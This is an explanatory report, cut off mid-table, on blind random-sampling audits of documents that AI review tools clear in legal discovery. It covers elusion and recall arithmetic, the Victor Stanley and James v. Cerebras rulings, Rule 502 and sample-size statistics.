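# Blind sampling audits of documents cleared by AI in legal review

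## What AI clearing is and why its errors stay hidden

A blind sampling audit checks document review by artificial intelligence. A lawyer reads a random sample of the documents the AI cleared, meaning those it did not flag, without knowing what the AI decided. Legal teams usually recheck the documents the AI flagged but rarely the ones it cleared, so a wrongly cleared document can drop out of a case before any person has read it. The audit is meant to estimate how often that happens.

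Document review means sorting a large collection of emails, reports, chat messages and other files according to a legal question. Most of the published evidence about it comes from discovery in United States lawsuits, in which each side must hand over the documents the other properly requests. Oard and Webber (2013) describe the process in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*. The requesting party writes its requests without having seen the other side's files. The producing party then searches its own files and hands over whatever falls within the requests. These documents are called "responsive", whether or not they are important to the case. The producing party may withhold privileged material, such as confidential correspondence with its lawyers. A court can punish it for handing over too little, or for burying the responsive documents under irrelevant ones.

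The party that holds the files runs the search, and the requesting party cannot see which documents the search left out. US federal and English rules require care in the search, but not perfection. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case and the amount at stake. PD 57AD, the practice direction on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, requires parties to search responsibly and conscientiously.

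### From reading everything to written instructions

Junior lawyers used to review documents by reading every one in turn. Oard and Webber cite an industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 1,700 to 2,000 hours to review 100,000 documents. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a 2012 RAND survey in which review and classification made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software. Most of the technology in this field is meant to reduce that cost, and all of it does so by reducing how much people have to read.

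Before AI review, lawyers using keyword search agreed on search terms, read the documents that matched and set the rest aside. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the usual name for the leftover documents, the "null set", and note that lawyers presume them to be non-responsive. Lawyers carried that presumption over to AI review.

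Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaced search terms with software that learns from lawyers' decisions. In the older version, TAR 1, lawyers code a training set of documents as responsive or not, and the software builds a statistical model of those choices. The team compares the model's predictions with lawyers' coding of a separate control set and adds training documents until the match is good enough. The model then scores the whole collection, and reviewers read from the highest-ranked document down to a cut-off. Nobody reads the documents below it. TAR 2, also known as continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software re-ranks the collection as reviewers work, usually putting the documents most likely to be responsive first, and the team stops once responsive documents have become rare.

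In generative review, a lawyer writes a prompt explaining what counts as responsive, much as one would brief human reviewers. A large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) applies the prompt to each document and returns a label, often with a written rationale. This method doesn't need a large set of labelled examples, though Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the prompt on a random sample before running it on everything. Some newer products use agents. In *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation*, Tai, Chivers and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the vendor Syllo in which several language models divide the work, including planning, quality control and settling disagreements between models, within guidelines that the users set. They report an average estimated recall of 97.8% over ten reviews, but this is a vendor's account of its own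 product.

In a conventional TAR review, a person normally reads a document before it goes to the other side, and the software mostly determines which documents nobody reads. A generative tool can do both. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, LinkedIn used aiR, a generative tool sold by Relativity. According to Relativity, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of result. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for those final decisions, and adds that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that the court analysed the tool as a new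 form of TAR. A decade of argument about checking TAR is therefore directly relevant to generative review.

After the tool has run, documents that the AI predicts to be relevant commonly go on to second-level human review, a step that Mondaq's *Know Your Toolset* assumes will happen. If the team skips that step, the documents go to the other side, whose lawyers have every reason to read them, so somebody opens them either way. Cleared documents go to neither the second-level reviewers nor the other side. In the workflow that Mondaq's *AI-first Discovery* recommends, people no longer do the first-pass review, so unless the team builds in a separate check, nobody reviews the software's decision to clear a document.

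Human review of the flagged pile can add to the AI's misses but cannot correct them. Reviewers can throw out flagged documents but cannot bring any back from the cleared pile, so the step can raise precision but can only lower recall (both defined below). Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, measured this effect using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Judged against a subject expert's reading of a random 1,000 of them, aiR found about 88% of the responsive documents when its own labels stood. When first-pass human reviewers had the final say over what it had flagged, the figure fell to 59.5%. The expert found only 73 responsive documents in the sample, so both percentages are rough, but this kind of review cannot raise recall whatever the exact figures.

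### Four outcomes and four numbers

Suppose an AI tool processes 100,000 documents for a lawsuit, flags 10,000 as responsive and clears the other 90,000. Suppose also that we know the right answer for every document, which we never do in practice. Every document then falls into one of four cells.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 4,000 (rightly flagged) | 6,000 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
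| AI cleared | 900 (misses) | 89,100 (rightly cleared) | 90,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | 95,100 | 100,000 |

Four ratios come out of the table:

- Precision = rightly flagged ÷ all flagged = 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 40%
- Elusion = misses ÷ all cleared = 900 ÷ 90,000 = 1%
- Recall = rightly flagged ÷ all responsive = 4,000 ÷ 4,900 = about 82%
- Richness = all responsive ÷ whole collection = 4,900 ÷ 100,000 = 4.9%

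Richness describes the collection, so it doesn't depend on which tool the team used. The other three describe how well the review went. Recall is closest to the producing party's duty because it measures what share the review found of the documents the other side was entitled to receive.

Elusion is the easiest measure to misread. It is the share of the cleared pile that is responsive, while recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. The cleared pile is huge and mostly irrelevant, and the responsive documents may be few, so elusion can be low even when recall is poor. Ahmadia and colleagues describe it as a common error to read an elusion rate of 1% as meaning that the review caught 99% of the responsive documents. In their worked example, a tool flags 100,000 documents out of a million, with precision of 55% and elusion of 5%, and recall is only 55%. In this report's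 running example, if elusion rose from 1% to 2% with the flagged pile unchanged, the misses would double to 1,800 and recall would drop from 82% to 69%. A tool that cleared all 100,000 documents would have an elusion rate of just 4.9% and recall of zero.

An audit that samples only the cleared pile therefore measures elusion, and getting from there to recall takes one more ingredient, the number of rightly flagged documents:

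Recall = (precision × flagged) ÷ (precision × flagged + elusion × cleared)

In the example, recall is 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 900). In practice, precision and elusion are both estimated from samples, so recall is subject to the uncertainty in both.

The formula also shows why checking flagged documents cannot replace checking cleared ones. Reviewers notice the 6,000 false alarms because they keep opening irrelevant documents, so they complain and someone fixes the prompt. Nobody complains about the 900 misses. If there were 9,000 misses instead, the flagged pile would be identical and precision would still be 40%, but recall would have fallen to 31%.

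Searchers can miss most of the relevant documents without realizing it. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a database about a train accident, reading results and refining their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the search looked successful to them. Grossman and Cormack also cite a later experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%. Both studies tested people running searches, not AI reviewers, but a legal team that reads only the documents its AI flagged is in the same position.

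### Where misses come from

The 900 misses in the example need not have anything in common. In some cases, the tool will have had the full text and a sound instruction and still given the wrong label. For example, an email approving "the same arrangement as last time" may look responsive only to a reader who knows what the arrangement was. Other misses are near the team's cutoff for clearing documents. aiR sorts documents into graded categories, and Cormack and Grossman found that it reached nearly 88% recall only if the team counted "marginal" documents, and those in a category labelled "error", as flagged. A team that treated them as cleared would have had more misses. Random sampling works well for scattered mistakes like these. A sample of 500 from the 90,000 cleared documents would contain five misses on average.

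A different sort of miss starts with the prompt. The lawyer who wrote it left out a project's code name, say, or described a request too narrowly, and the tool then faithfully clears documents that the other side asked for. Tai and colleagues point out that whoever drafts the prompt in a complex case does not yet know which factual issues are lying in the collection, and that packing many issues into one prompt can make the model less accurate on all of them. A random sample will pick up the resulting misses, but the auditor has to recognise them. A lawyer who reads the sample with the prompt's definition in mind will make the same omission and agree with the tool. Ahmadia and colleagues quote guidance that the person who writes the prompt should not be the one who codes the control documents, and the reasoning carries over to an audit. (Blindness, which keeps the auditor from leaning towards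 the tool's answer, does nothing for an auditor who shares the tool's misunderstanding.)

There isn't always a single correct standard for judging the prompt, either. In the opioid data, the first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers considered responsive. Cormack and Grossman stress that such disagreement is normal among professionals and does not make either reading unreasonable. A count such as "900 misses" therefore always depends on who judged the documents.

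Errors also arise when the tool never properly reads a document. A scanned contract is only an image until optical character recognition (OCR) turns it into text, and if that step fails, the tool may receive a blank page or gibberish. A very long document can exceed the amount of text a model accepts at once, and if the software cuts off the end, the model never receives a responsive paragraph on page 80. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) notes that newer models can analyse images and handwriting directly, which reduces the reliance on OCR. A random sample can find these failures only if the auditor opens the original file, since the extracted text will be just as empty for a person as it was for the software. The document must also be on the list from which the sample is drawn (the sampling frame). LinkedIn planned to apply 25 search strings before passing anything to aiR, so a document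 that matched none of them would never have reached the tool. If the frame contains only what the AI processed, a sample of any size will miss the documents that the search strings removed earlier.

The last cause is repetition. A human team spreads its mistakes over many readers with different habits. Software tends to treat similar documents similarly, so if it misreads one monthly safety report, it may well clear every such report in the collection. A sample is more likely to reveal a repeated error that affects more documents. If 600 of the 900 misses were monthly safety reports, a random sample of 500 cleared documents would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, and a lawyer who spotted it could search for the rest. If the error affected only 30 documents, the chance would be about 15%.

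Those 30 could be the most important documents in the case. A trivial calendar invitation and a damning memo each count as one miss in the elusion rate, and a small cluster of misses barely changes it. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore want reviewers to look at what the missed documents are as well as how many there are, and to treat a pattern among them as a sign of trouble even when the percentages look fine. For continuous-learning reviews, they also suggest sampling documents across the whole range of the software's scores to look for blind spots.

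## Checking only flagged documents in Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe

A legal team that reads only its flagged documents rarely learns what it missed. In *Victor Stanley*, a 2008 Maryland case, the team did learn, because the cleared documents went straight to the other side, whose lawyers read them. The team had used a keyword search, not AI, to look for privileged documents rather than responsive ones, so "flagged" here means held back as possibly privileged and "cleared" means free to hand over. Otherwise, the steps resembled those of an AI-first review, with software sorting the files and a lawyer checking only those it flagged.

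### The keyword screen and the 165 documents

Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set out the facts in his 2008 opinion in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* Creative Pipe and its co-defendants, Mark and Stephanie Pappas, first answered Victor Stanley's document requests on paper. Victor Stanley objected, and the court told both sides' computer experts to agree on a way to search the electronic files. Their protocol included nearly five pages of search terms for finding responsive documents. The defendants were responsible for finding the privileged documents among them.

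In March 2007 the defendants' lawyers told the court that reading every document for privilege would cause needless delay and expense. They asked the court to approve a "clawback" agreement, under which a party that mistakenly hands over a privileged document can demand it back without losing the privilege. A month later another judge extended the discovery deadline by four months, so the lawyers dropped the request and promised to review the documents one by one.

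The defendants' computer expert ran about 70 keywords, chosen by Mark Pappas and two lawyers, over the 4.9 gigabytes of files that had searchable text. John Monkman, a lawyer, then reviewed each file that matched a keyword. For another 33.7 gigabytes of files without searchable text, Monkman and Pappas checked page titles and read a document in full only if its title suggested privilege. The defendants never said exactly which files they had handed over, but Judge Grimm inferred that Victor Stanley had received every file that did not match a keyword.

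About a week after receiving the documents, Victor Stanley's lawyers found some that were potentially privileged, set them aside and told the other side. The total eventually reached 165, including emails between the defendants and their lawyers, draft discovery responses and papers about settlements in unrelated cases. The defendants said they had handed them over by accident, and implied that they came from the unsearchable files. Victor Stanley replied that all 165 contained searchable text. Judge Grimm noted that the defendants did not rebut Victor Stanley's account of how they had run the review.

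When Grimm read the 165 documents himself, he found that many had no claim to privilege, so the figure is not a count of misses. These included product photographs and an email from Victor Stanley's own lawyer. The opinion also doesn't give the total number of documents handed over, so nobody can calculate an elusion rate from it.

### What the judge said about sampling

Grimm ruled that the defendants had waived (lost) any privilege in the 165 documents. Courts disagreed at the time about whether accidental disclosure waived privilege. Under the strictest approach it always did, however careful the party had been, and Grimm thought the appeals court above him leaned that way. He also applied a middle approach, which weighs the precautions taken, the number and extent of the disclosures, any delay in correcting them, and the interests of justice. The precautions counted most heavily against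 the defendants, who had to prove that their search was reasonable but had not told the court which keywords they had used, why they had chosen them or whether anyone had tested the results.

Grimm wrote that "the only prudent way to test the reliability of the keyword search" was to sample both the documents it had marked as privileged and those it had not. The first sample would show whether the search had marked documents that were not privileged, and the second whether it had missed any that were. Monkman read only the documents the keywords caught, so he could not have noticed a privileged file that the search missed. The defendants' affidavits nonetheless gave the impression that the keywords had worked and that his review had confirmed it.

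Grimm also cited *In re Seroquel*, a 2007 Florida ruling in which the court criticised a company for using keywords to select documents for production without sampling or otherwise checking that the selection was complete. The argument for sampling therefore applied to production as well as privilege review.

Still, *Victor Stanley* is fairly weak authority for a blind sampling audit. Grimm set no sample size or acceptable error rate and did not mention blind review. The outcome also did not depend on sampling alone. The defendants would have lost the privilege anyway under the strict approach, and Grimm wrote that the abandoned clawback agreement would have protected them. But he did count the lack of any sample against the defendants, who had checked only their flagged documents.

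Whether a sample would have caught the problem depends on how many files the defendants handed over, which is unknown. Suppose all 165 documents were genuine misses. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one if the defendants had handed over 20,000 files, but only about a 56% chance if they had handed over 100,000. Finding one could have been enough, because the team could have learned from an email that a lawyer's name was missing from the keywords and searched for it next.

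### How Rule 502 changed the consequences

Less than four months after the ruling, Congress enacted Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The *Victor Stanley* defendants had already failed the middle approach, which is close to this test, so without a protective order they would probably lose again today. e-Discovery Team's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2010) describes a later case, *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, in which a court again found that a party had waived privilege by reviewing documents negligently before production.

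The committee that drafted Rule 502 explained that screening with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. The rule does not require random sampling, but a party that has sampled its outgoing documents and found few privileged ones has much better evidence of care than a party that can only name the software it used.

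Rule 502(d) gives stronger protection by letting a federal court order that disclosure in the case before it does not waive privilege, in that case or any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply however careless the party was, and the other side doesn't have to agree to it. A private agreement binds only the parties to it unless a court makes it part of an order. Senator Specter, quoted in a U.S. Congress report on the bill, complained that one accidentally disclosed document could make a party lose its privilege over every document on the same subject. Under Rule 502(a), only an intentional waiver can now extend to undisclosed documents.

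A 502(d) order would have let the *Victor Stanley* defendants keep their privilege, but Victor Stanley's lawyers would still have seen the documents. Grimm quoted an earlier ruling that a court order could not make the other side forget what it had learned. Rule 502 also protects a party only when it hands over too much. A clawback order doesn't help if an AI tool wrongly clears responsive documents and the other side never gets them. The party must still have made a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g).

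### What the flagged pile can tell a team

Reading flagged documents measures precision and shows how much time reviewers spend on false alarms. In the 100,000-document example from the previous section, 6,000 of the 10,000 flagged documents are false alarms. At the industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour, reading those 6,000 takes 100 to 120 hours. Reviewers can also see why the tool flagged them. For example, it may be reacting to the word "confidential" in an email footer, and changing the prompt might remove hundreds of false alarms. A random sample of a few hundred flagged documents is usually enough to reveal a problem this common.

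Checking only flagged documents is the right approach when false alarms do the most harm, as they can in privilege review. Each uncorrected false alarm is a document wrongly withheld from the other side. Judge Grimm observed that junior lawyers and paralegals tend to claim privilege too often, and that when judges read the documents, far fewer turn out to qualify. He added that claiming privilege without a factual basis can itself lead to sanctions. Once a 502(d) order has made accidental disclosure less harmful, a team could sensibly spend most of its checking time on flagged documents.

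Recall is a different matter. The table keeps the flagged pile from the example and changes only the elusion rate.

| Elusion rate | Misses among 90,000 cleared documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 98% |
| 1% | 900 | 82% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 60% |

A lawyer could read all 10,000 flagged documents without error and still not know which row describes the review. The 4,000 responsive documents among them are only a minimum for the total number of responsive documents, and estimating that total without bias requires reading some of the cleared documents.

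Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test result determines who gets a more reliable follow-up test. Prostate cancer screening is a well-documented example. Doctors commonly sent men for a biopsy if their blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) was above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, and most men below that level never had one. *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (Thompson, Pauler and colleagues, 2004) reports results from a trial that biopsied men whatever their PSA level. Among 2,950 men whose level had never gone above 4.0, the biopsies found cancer in 449 (15.2%), including 67 with high-grade cancer. No number of biopsies on men with high readings could have found these cancers.

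Checking a sample of cleared documents removes the bias only if the team weights the sample correctly. Suppose lawyers read all 10,000 flagged documents and a random 900 of the 90,000 cleared ones. They find 4,000 responsive documents among those flagged and, at 1% elusion, about nine in the sample. Dividing 4,000 by 4,009 gives a recall of 99.8%, which is far too high. The lawyers read only one in every hundred cleared documents, so each of the nine represents 100. The AI therefore missed about 900 responsive documents, and recall is 4,000 divided by 4,900, or about 82%.

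### Cheaper ways to look for misses

Teams can search the cleared pile without sampling it at random, and some of these checks find misses at much lower cost. The simplest is to look for things the team already knows about, such as a crucial memo, a project's code name or an attachment mentioned in a flagged email. For a privilege screen, the obvious search is for lawyers' names and email addresses. Victor Stanley said it had keyword-searched the text files it received in about an hour, using an ordinary desktop tool. The defendants could presumably have searched the outgoing files for their own lawyers just as quickly, and many of the 165 documents were communications with those lawyers. (They never disclosed their 70 keywords, so some of the names may already have been on the list.)

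A search like this finds only what somebody thought to look for. If a team checks 20 key documents and finds that the AI flagged 19, it cannot claim 95% recall. The team may have known about those 20 because they were easy to find, or may have used them to write the prompt. The AI could miss a much higher share of the relevant documents that the team doesn't know about.

Another option is to read the cleared documents closest to the cut-off, or a generative tool's "marginal" category if the team has treated it as cleared. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring cleared documents contain 400 of the 900 misses. Reviewers would find one miss for every 12 or 13 documents they read, against one per 100 in a random sample. This is a good way to recover missed documents, but it gives a poor estimate of the overall miss rate. Applying the 8% found in that band to all 90,000 cleared documents would give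 7,200 misses and a recall of 36%. If the team instead assumed that the other 85,000 contained no misses, it would think it had found everything after recovering the 400, when true recall would be 90%. The low-scoring misses are also likely to include some of the worst failures, such as unreadable scans or topics missing from the prompt.

Teams can also run a second model over the cleared pile and have lawyers read the documents on which the two models disagree, much like the second look at disputed documents in the Redgrave study, discussed below. This costs little per document, covers the whole pile, and is good at catching mistakes that only one model makes. But nobody reads a document that both models clear, and models that work from the same faulty prompt or the same failed text extraction will often make the same mistake.

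Estimating one model's recall from its overlap with a second model tends to give too high a figure, because models tend to miss the same documents. The more closely their mistakes match, the larger the overestimate. Suppose the second model searches the whole collection independently and finds 4,000 responsive documents, all confirmed by lawyers. The estimate is the share of those 4,000 that the first model also flagged. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 3,265 documents and the estimate would be the correct 82%. If the overlap were 3,800, the estimate would be 95%, although the first model had missed just as many documents as before.

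A random sample avoids these distortions because every cleared document has the same chance of selection, whatever its score and whether or not anyone suspected it. On average, the share of misses in the sample equals the share in the cleared pile. But the lawyer has to read many irrelevant documents. It therefore makes sense to run the quick searches first, move whatever they find to the flagged pile, and then sample what remains, so that the sample measures the review after those corrections.

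Faults in ordinary search software have caused similar trouble in criminal cases. The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) used Autonomy Introspect to search evidence. Wagstaff explained in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* (February 2025) that staff had to build search terms in a particular way to catch variations of a word, and that the office could have missed material it should have disclosed. According to a defence solicitor in the Law Gazette, finding one document required searching for "bribe." with the full stop. Luxton (2026) reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the SFO had checked all but three of the 66 past conviction cases it had identified for review, and had found nothing to cast doubt on any conviction.

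A random sample of the documents those searches did not return might have exposed the fault early. It would not have exposed a second fault, which the SFO discovered in November 2025. The software had not properly unpacked some container files (files that hold other files), so some of their contents may never have reached the review platform, where an auditor would have drawn the sample. Luxton estimated that this could affect about 20 cases. One was the London Mining bribery prosecution, which the SFO dropped in February 2026. The software had missed almost 600,000 items in that case, 19,000 of which needed review for disclosure, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure*. The SFO's *London Mining plc* page attributes the decision to trial delays, problems with witness evidence, and difficulties obtaining and reviewing material.

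## Sample size and the 3% limit in James v. Cerebras

A team that samples its cleared pile has to decide how many documents to read and how many misses to accept. Judge Grimm gave no number for either. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the federal court for the Northern District of California set both in an order he signed in the first week of July 2026, in *James v. Cerebras Systems Inc.* The order requires a party that uses AI to decide what it hands over to check a sample of the documents the AI excluded. The sample must be large enough for 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the elusion rate is not supposed to exceed 3%. The sample is more precise than the 2-point margin suggests, but the 3% limit is much looser than it sounds.

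### What the parties agreed to

The plaintiffs are authors who say that Cerebras, a company best known for making AI chips, trained its own language models on pirated books. The two sides negotiated the order and the judge approved it, so neither side contested its terms in court. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger, a discovery lawyer, calls it the first agreed order she has seen that treats generative review as its own category. Her first reaction was that she would never have agreed to any of it, and she points out that the federal rules don't require it.

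The order has separate rules for search terms, for TAR and for what it calls "AI responsiveness review". That last category is broad. It takes in large language models and several other kinds of software whenever a party uses them to decide whether to produce, withhold or redact a document. The party must tell the other side which model and version it is using, what it filtered out before the AI ran, how many documents the AI put in each category, and what its prompts were. If it changes a prompt, it has three business days to send the other side a marked-up copy. (About a week earlier, another judge in the same district had refused to order LinkedIn to disclose similar quality figures in *Schulte*.)

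The party must also report richness, recall, precision and elusion. Twigger explains that the parties must confer and take corrective measures if elusion exceeds 3%. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the order as stating that the rate "shall not exceed 3%", while eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* describes the figure as an expectation.

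The validation sample may be neither random nor blind. According to eDiscovery Today, the party has to disclose its validation method, and the order lists three: random sampling, "system-generated sampling" and an "external statistical method". The calculations below work only for a random sample. None of these accounts mentions blind review, so the lawyer reading the sample may well know that the AI cleared every document in it.

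The order does deal with search terms that remove documents before the AI runs, which Twigger calls "layering". A party has to disclose that it plans to layer, compare the number of hits with and without layering, and let the other side sample the documents the search terms excluded. Without that sample, the losses could go unnoticed. Suppose that, in the running example of 100,000 documents, search terms had already removed another 200,000 documents, of which 0.5% were responsive. That adds 1,000 misses. Elusion among the AI-cleared documents is still 1%, but recall over everything the party collected drops from 82% to 68%.

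### The earlier argument in Tremblay v. OpenAI

Judge Illman had seen lawyers argue about these numbers before, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 copyright case also brought by authors. The two sides disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and about how precise the sample should be. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a 2-point margin of error, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a 5-point margin. By the standard formula (derived below), the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of 3,383 documents and OpenAI's requires 385.

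Illman picked neither. He ordered each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review and to disclose those steps, how it chose a confidence level, and its "end-to-end recall", the share of all responsive documents in the collection that its whole process found. He set no minimum. Andrew Peck, a retired magistrate judge, comments in Exterro's *Reasonable and Proportionate Methodologies Sufficient to Meet Discovery Obligations* that judges in such disputes can sometimes do little more than decide the easy issues and tell the lawyers to keep talking.

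Other judges have also avoided choosing a number. Ahmadia and colleagues cite two more 2024 rulings from the same district. One, in litigation against Uber, required disclosure of recall and richness but set no percentage for either. The other, in litigation over social media and teenagers, required reasonable steps to validate the review but did not specify them. In *James*, the parties agreed on the number themselves. Their agreement combines the confidence level OpenAI wanted in *Tremblay* with the margin the plaintiffs wanted there. Twigger notes that Cerebras's law firm also defends OpenAI in its copyright cases.

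The *Tremblay* dispute over recall and elusion was partly about cost. A team can estimate recall by sampling the whole collection, but only the responsive documents in the sample count towards the estimate. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, by Lilith Bat-Leah of the discovery company Epiq, gives an example in which a lawyer reads 383 documents and finds eight that are responsive, six of which the software had caught. The estimated recall is 75%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. People who see "95%, plus or minus 5" on their sampling screen often assume that recall is accurate to within 5 points. An elusion estimate uses every document in the sample, so it takes much less review to get right, but it is less useful than a recall estimate.

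### Where 2,401 comes from

Suppose a share *p* of the cleared pile are misses, and a lawyer reads *n* cleared documents drawn at random. The share of misses in the sample will vary from one draw to the next, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). In about 95 draws out of 100, it will land within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. The margin of error, *E*, is therefore 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), and rearranging gives the sample size:

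*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

The difficulty is that *p* is the thing the team is trying to find out. The usual way round this is to assume the worst case. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50%, so a sample that is big enough for 50% is big enough for any other rate:

*n* = 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004 = 2,401

*Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2015) gives the same figure, along with 385 documents for a 5-point margin and 9,604 for a 1-point margin. Halving the margin requires four times as many documents. Going from 5 points to 2, as the *James* parties did, requires about six times as many.

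The formula does not include the size of the cleared pile. A correction for small piles, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) ÷ *N*), where *N* is the number of documents in the pile, makes little difference until the sample is a large part of the pile.

| Documents in the cleared pile | Sample for 95% confidence, 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,623 |
| 10,000 | 1,937 |
| 90,000 | 2,339 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,396 |
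| 10,000,000 | 2,401 |

Most people find this surprising, and lawyers sometimes ask for a fixed percentage of the pile instead. A 1% sample would be 50 documents from the smallest pile in the table, too few to be much use, and 100,000 from the largest, which would waste money.

The stated margin is misleading because it assumes that *p* is 50%, and no reasonable team would hand over its documents if half of those it had cleared were responsive. When the true rate is 3%, the margin for 2,401 documents is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 2,401), or about 0.7 percentage points. At 1%, it is about 0.4.

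This is lucky, because a real 2-point margin would be nearly useless here. As Levine stresses, the margin is a share of the whole population, not of the estimate, so 2 points of a 90,000-document pile is 1,800 documents, twice the number of misses in the example. A party that wanted to save money could argue for putting its expected rate of about 3% into the formula, which would give a 2-point margin with only 280 documents. The arithmetic would be correct, but a result of 3% would then mean anything from about 1% to 5%. An order like this one should therefore specify the number of documents and leave out the margin.

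### The same 1% from two samples

Suppose the lawyer reads 2,401 of the 90,000 cleared documents and finds 24 misses. Another team, with an identical pile, reads 300 and finds three. Both would report an elusion rate of 1%.

| | 24 misses in 2,401 | 3 misses in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed elusion rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 0.64% to 1.48% | 0.21% to 2.89% |
| Misses in the cleared pile | about 580 to 1,340 | about 190 to 2,600 |
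| Recall | 75% to 87% | 61% to 96% |

The recall figures assume that lawyers have read the flagged documents and confirmed that 4,000 of them are responsive. If that number is an estimate, the ranges are wider. A team with the larger sample can say that its review was probably decent, but with the smaller sample it couldn't tell a superb review from a poor one.

These are "exact", or Clopper-Pearson, intervals. The top of the range is the true rate at which a sample would contain this few misses, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time. The bottom is the rate at which a sample would contain this many, or more, only 2.5% of the time. The simpler method, which takes the observed rate plus or minus a margin of error, is unreliable when misses are rare. For three misses in 300, it gives a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 2.1%. The top of the range, which matters more, is also too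 low. If the lawyer found no misses, this method would give a margin of zero, wrongly implying that the sample had proved there were none in the pile. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested several ways of computing intervals for recall and found that the normal approximation, the method then in use, often gave ranges that contained the true value less frequently than they should.

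Bat-Leah sensibly advises lawyers to base decisions on the lower end of the recall range, but she is wrong to claim that every value in the range is equally likely. With 24 misses in 2,401 sampled documents, a true rate near 1% fits the sample much better than one near 1.48%. The reason to use the lower end is that the producing party has to be able to defend its review even if the sample happened to contain unusually few misses.

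### What a clean sample proves

If the lawyer finds no misses in the sample, there may still be some among the documents that weren't sampled. With a true miss rate *p*, the chance that *n* random documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of 300 is clean, the lawyer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

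The exact minimum for a 1% ceiling is 299 documents. For a 0.1% ceiling it is 2,995, or about 3,000. In the example, 299 clean documents would show that there were fewer than 900 misses in the pile and that recall was above 82%. A clean sample of 2,401 would put the true rate below about 0.125%, which is at most 112 misses, and recall above 97%. (The rule gives a ceiling only. A two-sided 95% interval is a little more cautious and has its upper end at about 3.7 ÷ *n*.)

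Requiring a sample with no misses leaves the lawyer little to read, but it can fail good reviews. If the true elusion rate were 0.5%, recall in the example would be about 90%, yet a sample of 299 would come back clean only 22% of the time. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm warns that such a test is likely to reject a review whose recall is adequate. He puts the number of documents to review at about 12 divided by the richness of the collection for a test that passes only on zero misses, and about 400 divided by richness for a proper estimate of recall. At the example's 4.9%, that is about 245 documents against 8,200.

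The figure of 12 follows from the rule of three if the target is 75% recall, which means missing a quarter of the responsive documents. When the cleared pile is most of the collection, elusion is about a quarter of richness, so the rule's sample size, 3 divided by elusion, is about 12 divided by richness.

This all assumes that the lawyer recognises every miss in the sample. In Bat-Leah's examples, the reviewers code with "perfect accuracy", which no real reviewer does. A lawyer who overlooks half the misses will estimate about half the true miss rate, and the confidence interval will be just as narrow.

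### How many misses pass

A limit of 3% could mean that the rate in the sample must not exceed 3%, or that the sample must give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%. These are easy to confuse because the order uses the 95% figure to set the sample size, and a reader could assume that it applies to the limit too.

| Documents read | Misses allowed if the sample's own rate must not exceed 3% | Misses allowed for 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3% |
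|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | 9 | 3 |
| 2,401 | 72 | 58 |

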